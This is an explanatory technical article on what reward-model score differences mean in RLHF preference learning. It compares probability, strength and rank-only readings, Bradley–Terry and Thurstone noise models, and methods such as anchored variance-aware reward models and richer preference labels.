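# What reward differences mean in preference learning

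## What a reward difference is and three ways to read it

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its output. A person reads two responses to the same prompt (the text a user typed in) and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives a single number to a response to a given prompt. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release.

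A reward difference is the reward model's score for one response minus its score for another response to the same prompt. A developer learns little from one score alone, because the preference data only compare responses with each other. Researchers disagree about what the size of the difference means. Some think it indicates how often people would prefer the first response, some think it measures how much better that response is, and some think only its sign matters.

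### From comparisons to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks.

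*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the version that popularised the method for chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote and judged responses. For each of some 33,000 prompts in the comparison data, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between six and 36. Two contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time. If every pair divided people to the same degree, and the contractors judged independently, this would mean that roughly 84 percent of people favour the more popular response in a pair. To build the reward model, the team took a language model with six billion parameters, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a single number instead.

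The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies league tables in sport. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Solving for the gap, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) does, gives

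$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, then, the gap is the log-odds of preference. A gap of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1.

Fitting works by minimising a loss over the labelled pairs. For a pair in which a person preferred $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first response of a pair, and let $d$ be its score minus the second's. The average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, and its slope in $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, so the predicted probability equals the share of people and $d$ equals the log-odds of $p$. If everyone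 prefers the same response, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap in that response's favor grows.

Once the reward model is ready, training turns to the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps it from straying far from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. In symbols, the policy $\pi$ should make the average of

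$$r(x,y) - \beta \big( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

as large as possible, where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The recipe worked well for OpenAI: people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of GPT-3, an earlier model of the same size, 85 percent of the time.

### Three claims about the same number

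In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example that distinguishes the readings. In one pair of responses, the texts are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In another pair, on a different prompt, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the correctly spelled text in the first pair and the accurate information in the second. If 98 out of 100 people do so in each pair, the odds are 49 to 1 for both, and a reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly gives both pairs a reward gap of 3.9.

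On the probability reading, a fixed function called the link function converts the gap into the chance that a person prefers the first response. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is the logistic function. The claim is easy to test in principle by showing both pairs to another hundred people and counting how many prefer the first response in each. In the example, the claim holds for both pairs. Christiano and colleagues explain their scores this way, comparing them to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

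The size of a gap has this meaning only under the link function that the developers used in fitting. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious. Under that assumption, a gap of 2 stands for a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.88, and no gap can stand for more than 0.95, so none could represent the 98 percent in the example.

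There is also a practical objection to the probability reading. Most datasets hold one judgment per pair, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that a single judgment can't show how often people would prefer one response to the other. That is right for a pair taken alone, but a reward model pools what it learns across many similar pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that the fitted reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true score varies smoothly with a numerical summary of the text and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability reading can therefore still hold with one label per pair, but it then depends on how well the model generalises.

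The strength reading takes the gap as a measure of how much better the first response is. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a gap of 5 must then be worth exactly five improvements with a gap of 1. These improvements may be on different prompts, so equal gaps of 3.9 would mean that correcting the spelling is worth as much as removing the dangerous advice. Two spelling corrections would be worth more. Hardly anyone believes either claim. In Whitfill and Slocum's own illustration, the medical fix has a value of 100 and each of two cosmetic fixes has a value of 0.2.

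Reward differences can even make a trivial correction look like a larger improvement than an important one. Suppose 99 people in 100 notice the misspelling but only 97 know enough medicine to spot the bad advice. The spelling gap is then 4.6 and the medical gap 3.5.

The strength reading still has some basis. People do waver more between responses of nearly equal quality, and when wavering is the main source of split votes, the frequency and strength of preference will rise together. But that is an empirical claim about people, and the formula assumes it. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that data on winners alone cannot always identify the best model. Other work treats strength as something a reward model must be trained explicitly to learn. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a good reward difference has the correct sign and a size that reflects the degree of preference. *ResponseRank*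 (2025) separately measures how well a model predicts people's choices and how well it recovers the size of the differences in value.

On the rank-only reading, a positive gap means that the first response is better, and the size of the gap means nothing. In the example, the first response is better in both pairs, but this reading leaves open which correction matters more. Sun and colleagues defend the reading on practical grounds. They argue that a reward model is meant to find good responses, so it only needs to learn the true scores up to a transformation that preserves their order. Such a transformation may distort the preference probabilities, but they argue that it does not affect the result of optimisation. This is clearly true of the methods they have in mind, such as drawing several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. It is not true of the penalised objective above,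 which weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so its result depends on the size of the reward differences.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the Bradley–Terry loss "only asks the reward model to rank pairs correctly". That describes accuracy, but the loss also depends on the size of the reward gap. If the preferred response scores only 0.1 higher, the pair is ranked correctly, but the loss is still 0.64 and training will keep widening the gap. The InstructGPT paper describes the reward difference in the same formula as the log-odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other.

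### Changes to the scores that leave each reading intact

One way to clarify what a number means is to ask which changes would preserve its meaning. For instance, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the number but not the information it carries. For each reading of reward scores, the table shows which changes would preserve the meaning and gives a decision that the reading would justify if true.

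| Reading | Permitted changes to the scores | A change that breaks it | A decision it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Add a constant to all scores for a prompt; the constant may differ from prompt to prompt | Doubling every score: a gap of 2 becomes 4, and 0.88 becomes 0.98 | Forecasting how a vote between two responses will split |
| Strength | The same constants, and one positive multiplier shared by all prompts | Doubling the scores on the spelling prompt only | Accepting a loss on one prompt for a larger gain on another |
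| Rank-only | Any increasing function of the scores within a prompt, not necessarily the same one for each prompt | Swapping the order of two responses to one prompt | Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows in a one-line proof that adding a constant $c(x)$ to both scores for the prompt $x$ leaves every preference probability unchanged, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A medical answer with a score of 5 may be worse than a spelling answer with a score of 1, and we cannot tell which is better from data that only compares responses to the same prompt.

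The multiplier in the strength row only sets the unit. If every gap doubles, two gaps of 1 still add up to one gap of 2, and a developer who also doubles $\beta$ in the training objective gets the same policy. But a multiplier for only one prompt would change how much spelling counts relative to medicine. Sun and colleagues' condition is slightly stronger than the one in the rank-only row. It also covers responses to different prompts, so the same increasing function has to apply to every prompt.

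Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this bookkeeping in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two sets of scores may be impossible to tell apart from a given kind of data. This is harmless if both give the same result in the intended use, but otherwise the data is too ambiguous for that use. They study agents that act over many steps and people who compare whole courses of action. Unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a known level of noise, fix the total reward of each course of action up to an added constant. Choices between gambles fix it up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, the same freedom as in the strength row. On their own, comparisons without noise reveal the order of the total rewards but nothing about their sizes.

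Noisy answers carry more information than perfect ones because people in this model err more often when the two options are close in value, so the error rate indicates how far apart the options are. The result on gambles also suggests a test of preference strength that doesn't use vote shares: asking whether someone would give up a certain correction of the spelling error for a one-in-a-hundred chance of removing the medical error. A person who says yes values the medical correction at more than a hundred times the spelling correction, whatever the two gaps are.

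Although the rows of the table grow more permissive from top to bottom, scores good enough for the probability reading are sure to be good enough for the strength reading only if people's choices are produced by the same value one cares about, through the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues make this assumption and warn that real data is unlikely to satisfy it perfectly. The spelling and medical pairs violate it because they have the same frequency of choice but very different values.

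Routine processing of reward scores can change which of the three readings hold. The InstructGPT team added one constant to all scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero. This leaves every gap unchanged, so all three readings still hold. Christiano and colleagues also gave the scores a constant spread. They explained the normalisation by noting that the data does not determine the position of the rewards, which justifies the shift but not the change of spread. Changing the spread multiplies every gap by a common factor. Putting the rescaled gaps back into the logistic function therefore gives the wrong probabilities, though the ratios between gaps and the order of the responses stay the same.

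### One score for every purpose

In practice, people use the same number for all these purposes. Lambert lists two standard uses of a Bradley–Terry reward model: picking the best of several finished responses, which requires only their order, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where size matters. The same chapter describes the model's output as the relative likelihood that a person would choose the text, which is close to the probability reading, and later as the answer to "How good is this whole answer?", which is close to the strength reading. The RLHF Book's accompanying *Lecture 8* calls this habit a risk of the whole field, which treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable without saying so.

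Some uses fall outside all three readings because they depend on the score of a single response. For example, a company might want to send a question to a stronger model, or block a response, whenever the reward model's score is low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the absolute score has no probabilistic meaning of its own. It suggests a further calibration step to convert scores into probabilities before using them for routing or safety decisions.

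The InstructGPT team used their reward model to train the policy, to choose among versions of the model from the earlier stage of training, and to decide an internal contest for the best introductory text to put before GPT-3's prompts. Choosing a version by its average score depends on the size of reward gaps as well as their sign, because the difference between two averages over the same prompts is the average of the gaps. A gain on one prompt can therefore offset a loss on another, which only the strength reading allows. If a version corrects the spelling on two prompts and introduces the dangerous medical advice on a third, then with the gaps from the example it gains 3.9 twice and loses 3.9 once. Its average is 1.3 points higher, so it is selected.

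## Choosing between the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone noise models

The gap of 3.9 for the spelling and medical pairs depends on the logistic function. Fitting the same votes with the normal cumulative distribution function would give a gap of 2.05. Both link functions assume that each response has a quality, that noise disturbs how good it seems, and that the judge picks whichever response seems better. They differ in the shape they assume for the noise.

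### Quality plus noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out this picture in the 1920s. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that the same object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, so that A seems better on one occasion and B on another. Each object's scale value is its most common impression. The law gives the distance between two scale values:

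$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\,r_{12}\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the impressions that the two objects make, and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgment. The value $x_{12}$ is the share of judgments that favor the first object, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve, so it is 0 for an even split and 1.28 for 90 percent. In Case V, Thurstone's simplest version, every object has the same standard deviation.

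In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry instead gave each item a positive number and set its chance of winning to its share of the pair's total, so an item with a 9 beats an item with a 1 nine times in ten. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports as the main fields that use such methods. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley–Terry model*, Springall later made the logarithm of each item's number a weighted sum of the item's measured features. A reward model computes this logarithm with a neural network instead, which lets it score responses that nobody has compared.

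In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula without mentioning noise. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. It follows that each option can be assigned a positive number proportional to its probability of being chosen. Sun and colleagues start from this rule and treat the reward score as the logarithm of that number.

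Thurstone's picture leads to the Bradley–Terry formula if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Let $d$ be the first response's quality minus the second's. The first response wins when $d + \varepsilon_1 > \varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent noise terms. A Gumbel variable falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$, so if $\varepsilon_1 = t$, the first response wins with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over all values of $t$, and substituting $v = e^{-t}$, gives

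$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(t+d)}\big)\, e^{-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}\big)\,dt = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-v(1+e^{-d})}\,dv = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Normal noise takes one step. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs, so

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two spreads. This is the Thurstone model. If the combined spread is 1, it reduces to $P = \Phi(d)$, which statisticians call the probit link.

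### Disagreement between people and wavering within one person

Sun and colleagues give one possible account of where the noise comes from when people label chatbot responses. Each response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each response and picks the higher total. A given annotator's choice is therefore deterministic, and the randomness comes from drawing an annotator from the population. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a standard normal distribution, the result is the probit link. In either case, the distribution must be the same for every prompt and every pair of responses.

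The logistic version can hold for every pair among three responses A, B and C, because independent Gumbel biases, one for each response, make all three bias differences logistic. The technical objection is that the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, and a sum of independent logistic variables isn't logistic. Sun and colleagues answer that these two differences aren't independent, because both contain the bias for B.

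The Bradley–Terry formula follows whether the randomness comes from the annotator or from the comparison, but the two accounts describe very different populations. Suppose 70 votes out of 100 favour a response. It may be that 70 people would always choose it and 30 never would, or that all 100 people waver and choose it 70 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85 either way. A developer could tell the cases apart by asking the same people again on another day. Nobody in the first population would change their answer, while about 42 percent of the second would.

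Thurstone's 1927 paper describes impressions that vary from one occasion to the next. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) applies Case V to a group of observers who each judged a pair only once, so the noise could come from differences between people. Preference datasets usually resemble the 1928 study. This weakens the case for reading reward differences as strength of preference, because the best support for that reading was that people waver more when two responses are close in quality. A terse answer and a chatty one might split people 70 to 30 even though everyone feels strongly, and the reward gap of 0.85 would then describe the relative sizes of the two groups.

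### The same votes under two link functions

The table converts three vote shares into gaps.

| Vote share | Odds | Logistic gap | Probit gap | Logistic gap divided by probit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |

The last column rises because the Gumbel model gives extreme impressions more probability than the normal model does, so explaining a near-unanimous vote takes a larger gap. If the column were constant, the two links would differ only in their unit, and a strength reading could use either. Instead, the gap for a share of 0.99 is 5.4 times the gap for 0.70 under the logistic link, but 4.4 times under the probit. On the scale of Bradley and Terry's positive numbers, where the odds measure the advantage, the advantage at 0.99 is 42 times the advantage at 0.70.

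The choice of link can reverse a decision even when the votes are the same. For example, a new version of a chatbot might improve its answers to five prompts, where 70 percent of people prefer the new answer each time, and worsen its answer to a sixth, where 99 percent prefer the old one. Under the logistic link, the gains add up to 4.2 and the loss is 4.6, so the developer keeps the old version. Under the probit link, the gains add up to 2.6 and the loss is 2.3, so the developer switches.

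Data can in principle show which link is right, because reward gaps must add up along a chain. If 90 percent prefer A to B and 90 percent prefer B to C, the logistic link predicts that 98.8 percent prefer A to C, and the probit predicts 99.5 percent. In a thousand votes between A and C, about 12 would go to C under the logistic link and about 5 under the probit. Datasets with one vote per pair are far too imprecise to detect this difference. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic function's popularity in rating systems partly to a better empirical fit and partly to mathematical convenience.

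Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, tested the probit and logistic links on votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two language models. Each score belongs to a language model rather than a single response, so there are many votes per pair. They fitted the scores on half of the votes and measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the vote shares in the other half, repeating this with many random splits and with groups of 5 to 21 chatbots. They set a threshold for the misfit using simulated data that followed the formula. About 10 percent of the splits exceeded it for small groups, compared with about 60 percent for 21 chatbots. Both links fitted well in small groups and badly in large ones, so these votes give little reason to prefer either. The shared failure in large groups also suggests that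 part of the misfit comes from something other than the shape of the noise.

### Small differences and noisy judgments

One candidate is the size of the noise, which both formulas hold at a single value for every prompt and response. Suppose instead that it has a spread $s$. The probability becomes

$$P = F\!\left(\frac{q_1 - q_2}{s}\right),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the qualities of the two responses and $F$ is either link. Votes reveal only the ratio inside the brackets. Under the logistic link, a quality difference of 1 with a spread of 1 gives a vote share of 0.73, and so does a difference of 10 with a spread of 10. More votes pin down the 0.73 but never separate the two cases, so the quality difference is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

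If the noise has the same spread for every prompt, the spread only sets the unit of reward. If the spread differs between prompts, each fitted gap is a quality difference divided by that prompt's spread, so the gaps can't be read as strength of preference. For example, Whitfill and Slocum's values are 100 for the medical correction and 0.2 for the cosmetic one, yet both corrections could get 98 percent of the votes if judgments of the medical pair were 500 times as noisy.

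Spreads can also differ between responses to the same prompt. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) gives an example of three specimens, each with a spread one and a half times that of the one before. If, for instance, specimens A, B and C have scale values of 0, 2 and 5 and spreads of 2, 3 and 4.5, then B is favoured over A in 71 percent of judgments, and so is C over B, although C is one and a half times as far from B as B is from A.

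Enough comparisons among the same items can recover some of this information. Thurstone, in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), developed a way to estimate each item's spread and a criterion for deciding when the data require separate spreads. K responses to a prompt give K(K−1)/2 vote shares, and there are 2K−2 unknown scale values and spreads once the analyst has fixed a zero and a unit. Two responses give one share for two unknowns, and it takes at least four responses to have as many shares as unknowns. Each share also needs many votes. Even then, the unit may differ from prompt to prompt, since no comparison connects one prompt with another.

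### Limited attention and default choices

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, traces uneven noise to the effort that a judgment takes. In Xing's model the log-odds of a choice are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

$\Delta$ is the difference a person would find after weighing everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ represents attention, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer or a liking for a familiar format. Rational inattention, an economic theory in which people balance better decisions against the effort of taking in information, motivates the formula. If $\kappa$ is the effort per unit of information, the best strategy gives a logistic choice rule with $\beta = 1/\kappa$. Xing presents the formula as a simplified description, not a strict consequence of the theory.

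A vote share of 0.55, with log-odds of 0.2, then has several explanations. The responses may be nearly equal, with $\Delta = 0.2$ and full attention ($\beta = 1$), which Xing calls "hard because close". One response may be far better, with $\Delta = 4$, but hardly anyone notices ($\beta = 0.05$), as when a fluent medical answer gives a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph. Xing calls this "hard because hidden". Or the winner may be the worse response, with $\Delta = -0.3$ and a default of 0.5 in its favour. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a gap of 0.2 in all three cases. Xing proves that any proposed scores and attention levels can fit the observed choice probabilities perfectly, given a suitable set of defaults. Training a larger reward model on more votes of the same kind cannot resolve this ambiguity.

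Low attention means more labels are needed, even when its level is known and there are no defaults. Xing shows that the information a label gives about the difference shrinks with the square of $\beta$. By Xing's bound, a test that gets the sign of a difference of 1 wrong at most 5 percent of the time needs at least 4 labels when $\beta$ is 1, and at least 325 when $\beta$ is 0.1. An even split is therefore weak evidence that a pair is worth labeling further, because it may only mean that labelers are paying little attention to what matters.

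Uneven attention can make even the order of the fitted scores wrong. In Xing's example, a prompt has three responses, with A truly better than B and B better than C. People easily notice B's advantage over C but miss most of A's advantages. In a moderate version of the example, 60 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 88 percent prefer B to C. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but no set of three scores reproduces these shares under the logistic link, so the fit can only approximate them. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, about 1.11 for B and zero for C. B scores highest because its large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

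Such inconsistencies can be detected because, if scores explain the votes, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) must sum to zero. Xing looked for violations in 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that Makur and Singh also used. Violations accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, a small but statistically significant excess over the 2.5 percent that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). Xing cautions that pooling votes across prompts and people can create violations without any lack of attention.

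The loop test also cannot detect a preference that adds a fixed amount to each response's score. If people favour concise answers in this way, every loop still sums to zero and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, even though its scores mix quality with brevity. Xing suggests adding other measurements, such as response times, which may show where a judgment was hard.

### Reward models that predict a spread

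Some researchers let the reward model estimate the noise itself. It then outputs two numbers for each response, a mean and a spread. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, combine both noise shapes. Each response's reward follows a normal distribution, and the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function averaged over the possible gaps:

$$P = \int \sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(z \mid \mu_1-\mu_2,\ \sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}\right)dz.$$

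The logistic function in this formula has a fixed width, so doubling every mean and every spread changes the probabilities. The formula still doesn't separate the quality difference from the noise, because a mean gap of 2 with no spread gives a probability of 0.88, and so does a mean gap of 4 with a combined spread of about 2.9. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that the spread alone was a poor measure of uncertainty, since its importance depends on the distance between means. They instead measured uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps, on average, with those of other responses.

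To test this measure, they reversed a growing fraction of the training labels. Uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, because a dataset with nearly all labels reversed is consistent again. The disagreement among five separately trained Bradley–Terry models did not follow this pattern. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their model picked the better response 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. They also subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward during reinforcement learning. The policy's win rate then improved for longer and peaked higher than with the ordinary model, where it peaked at around step 600 and then declined. This is good evidence that the overlap measure is useful for finding unreliable rewards, but it does not show how much better one response is than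 another.

### Fixing the scale with two anchors

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) address the identification problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They use the Thurstone model with a learned mean $r$ and spread $s$ for each response, and first prove what comparisons cannot determine. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Bradley–Terry scores. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying all means and spreads by the same positive number changes no preference probability. Every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so this multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt.

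Their remedy is to ask a second kind of question, about one response at a time: is it above a low bar $\tau_1$, and is it above a high bar $\tau_2$? These bars are the anchors. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the normal scores of the probabilities of clearing them, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

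Take bars at 0 and 2 and four responses, A and B to one prompt, C and D to another.

| Response | Clears the low bar | Clears the high bar | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 2.3% | 0 | 1 |
| C | 97.7% | 2.3% | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 50% | 0.003% | 0 | 0.5 |

In direct comparisons, 92 percent of judgments favour A over B and 92 percent favour C over D, but the bar judgments show that A's lead over B is twice C's lead over D. This works only if the bars mean the same thing on both prompts, and if the comparisons and the bar judgments draw on the same underlying impression of quality. The last row also shows that the arithmetic is fragile when a bar is far from a response, because almost no one would judge that D clears the high bar. Fang and colleagues point out that bars carry little information when they are extreme or too close together.

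They trained on four datasets with several votes per pair: MultiPref (about 8,000 pairs), HelpSteer2 (9,000), HelpSteer3 (20,000) and PersonalLLM (40,000). The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not people. The team used each pair's vote share as a soft label (a training target between 0 and 1) and discarded pairs whose votes split evenly, which removed the most contested comparisons.

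The ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only through smaller gaps. Fang and colleagues confirmed this by training one copy on vote shares and another on majority winners, and the first produced smaller gaps. This is correct on the probability reading, since a 70 percent vote should give a gap of 0.85. But it is a mistake on the strength reading whenever people disagree about a large difference, because the gap then looks like that of a trivial one. Adding a learned spread alone did not solve the problem. The predicted means and spreads stayed strongly correlated until the team added the anchors.

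None of the datasets contained anchor labels, so the team generated them with other models. One set came from Skywork, an existing reward model, and two came from versions of DeepSeek-V4, a language model that graded each response on six qualities. The bars were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores. The proof is sound for labels that come from the same noisy impressions as the votes, and the team's simulation, which met this condition, recovered both means and spreads. The generated labels don't meet it. Skywork's scores are fixed, so labels based on them contain no disagreement between people, and a spread learned from them partly reflects how hard it is to predict Skywork's score from the text. The scale also comes from Skywork or DeepSeek rather than from the people who voted.

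The anchored models did better on most benchmark comparisons. Among eight-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, those with anchors had an accuracy of 80.7 to 83.1 percent on RewardBench, compared with 72.6 percent for Bradley–Terry and 78.3 percent for the model with a learned spread. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human votes, the anchored models scored 60.5 to 61.3 percent, barely different from Bradley–Terry at 60.4 percent and the learned-spread model at 60.9 percent. When trained on HelpSteer2, the anchored models had almost no advantage on RewardBench either.

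A simpler explanation for the gains is that the anchored models were trained on labels from stronger models. The Skywork model that supplied anchor labels scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench by itself, and the team trained none of the baselines on the anchor labels. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels would have separated the effect of fixing the scale from the effect of learning from Skywork's and DeepSeek's labels.

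Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a language model with one billion parameters. They evaluated the results on 500 prompts with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. In best-of-n selection, which here kept the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses, the anchored models yielded better responses than all the baselines. Ranking responses by a low quantile of the reward distribution improved results further. At the 25th percentile, for example, the score is the mean minus 0.67 times the spread, so a response with a slightly lower mean can rank higher if its spread is small enough.

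The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. Three models had performed about equally in best-of-n selection: the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares, the one trained on majority winners, and the unanchored model with a learned spread. Under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the policies trained with the last two soon deteriorated by UltraRM's scores, while the anchored models gave stable improvement. Testing a reward model only on choosing among finished responses can therefore miss faults that matter once a policy is trained against its scores.

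## Collecting labels that show how strong a preference is

Fang and colleagues took their anchor labels from other models. A developer could instead learn how strong a preference is from the people who compare the responses. Besides recording which response a person prefers, the developer can ask several people about the same pair, let each person answer "slightly better" or "clearly better", ask how much money the improvement would be worth, or record how long the choice took.

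| Label | What it measures | Extra cost | Reading it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | Which response one person picked on one occasion | None | Rank-only; probability only by pooling similar pairs |
| Repeated votes | The vote share for a pair | One full judgment per vote | Probability |
| Graded choice | A rough order of strengths for one annotator | One more click | Rank-only, and a coarse version of strength |
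| Willingness to pay | The most a person would pay for the better response | About 6–10 percent more time | Strength, if money measures value |
| Response time | How long reading and deciding took | Almost none | Strength, if people are slow because the responses are close in value |

Repeated votes measure how common a preference is, but a good estimate requires many votes. If 70 percent of people favour a response, its share of the votes from four annotators has a standard error of 23 percentage points. With 100 annotators, the standard error is still 4.6 points.

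Graded answers are easy to collect, but they only rank improvements. An annotator who calls the medical correction "clearly better" and the spelling correction "slightly better" has shown which matters more, but not whether the medical correction is worth two spelling corrections or 500. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection to five-point scales.

### Why winners are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove their result about winners using a choice between two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose model A answers a medical question accurately but misspells a word in its other reply, while model B gives dangerous medical advice but spells everything correctly. The labels then record one win for each model. The operator of a medical service would choose A, but the operator of a proofreading tool that nobody consults about health might choose B.

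Both operators agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would supply identical labels. An algorithm that receives only these labels and the list of available models must return the same model to both operators, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because each one shows only which response to a prompt is better. Therefore, no algorithm that uses only this information can find the best available model for every possible set of preferences.

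Training does make trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. A higher loss on one pair doesn't always mean a worse answer, but DPO was still trading higher loss on some prompts for lower loss on others, with no information about which prompts mattered more.

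### What the proof assumes

The theorem only rules out a guarantee. If one available model is best on every prompt, or if most improvements are about equally valuable, labels that record only the winner may be enough. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines the separate question of how much a developer can lose. It describes a language model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, plus a rule that assigns questions to strategies, and it treats preference training as changing only the rule. There are far more possible questions than strategies, so the rule can't pick the ideal strategy for each question.

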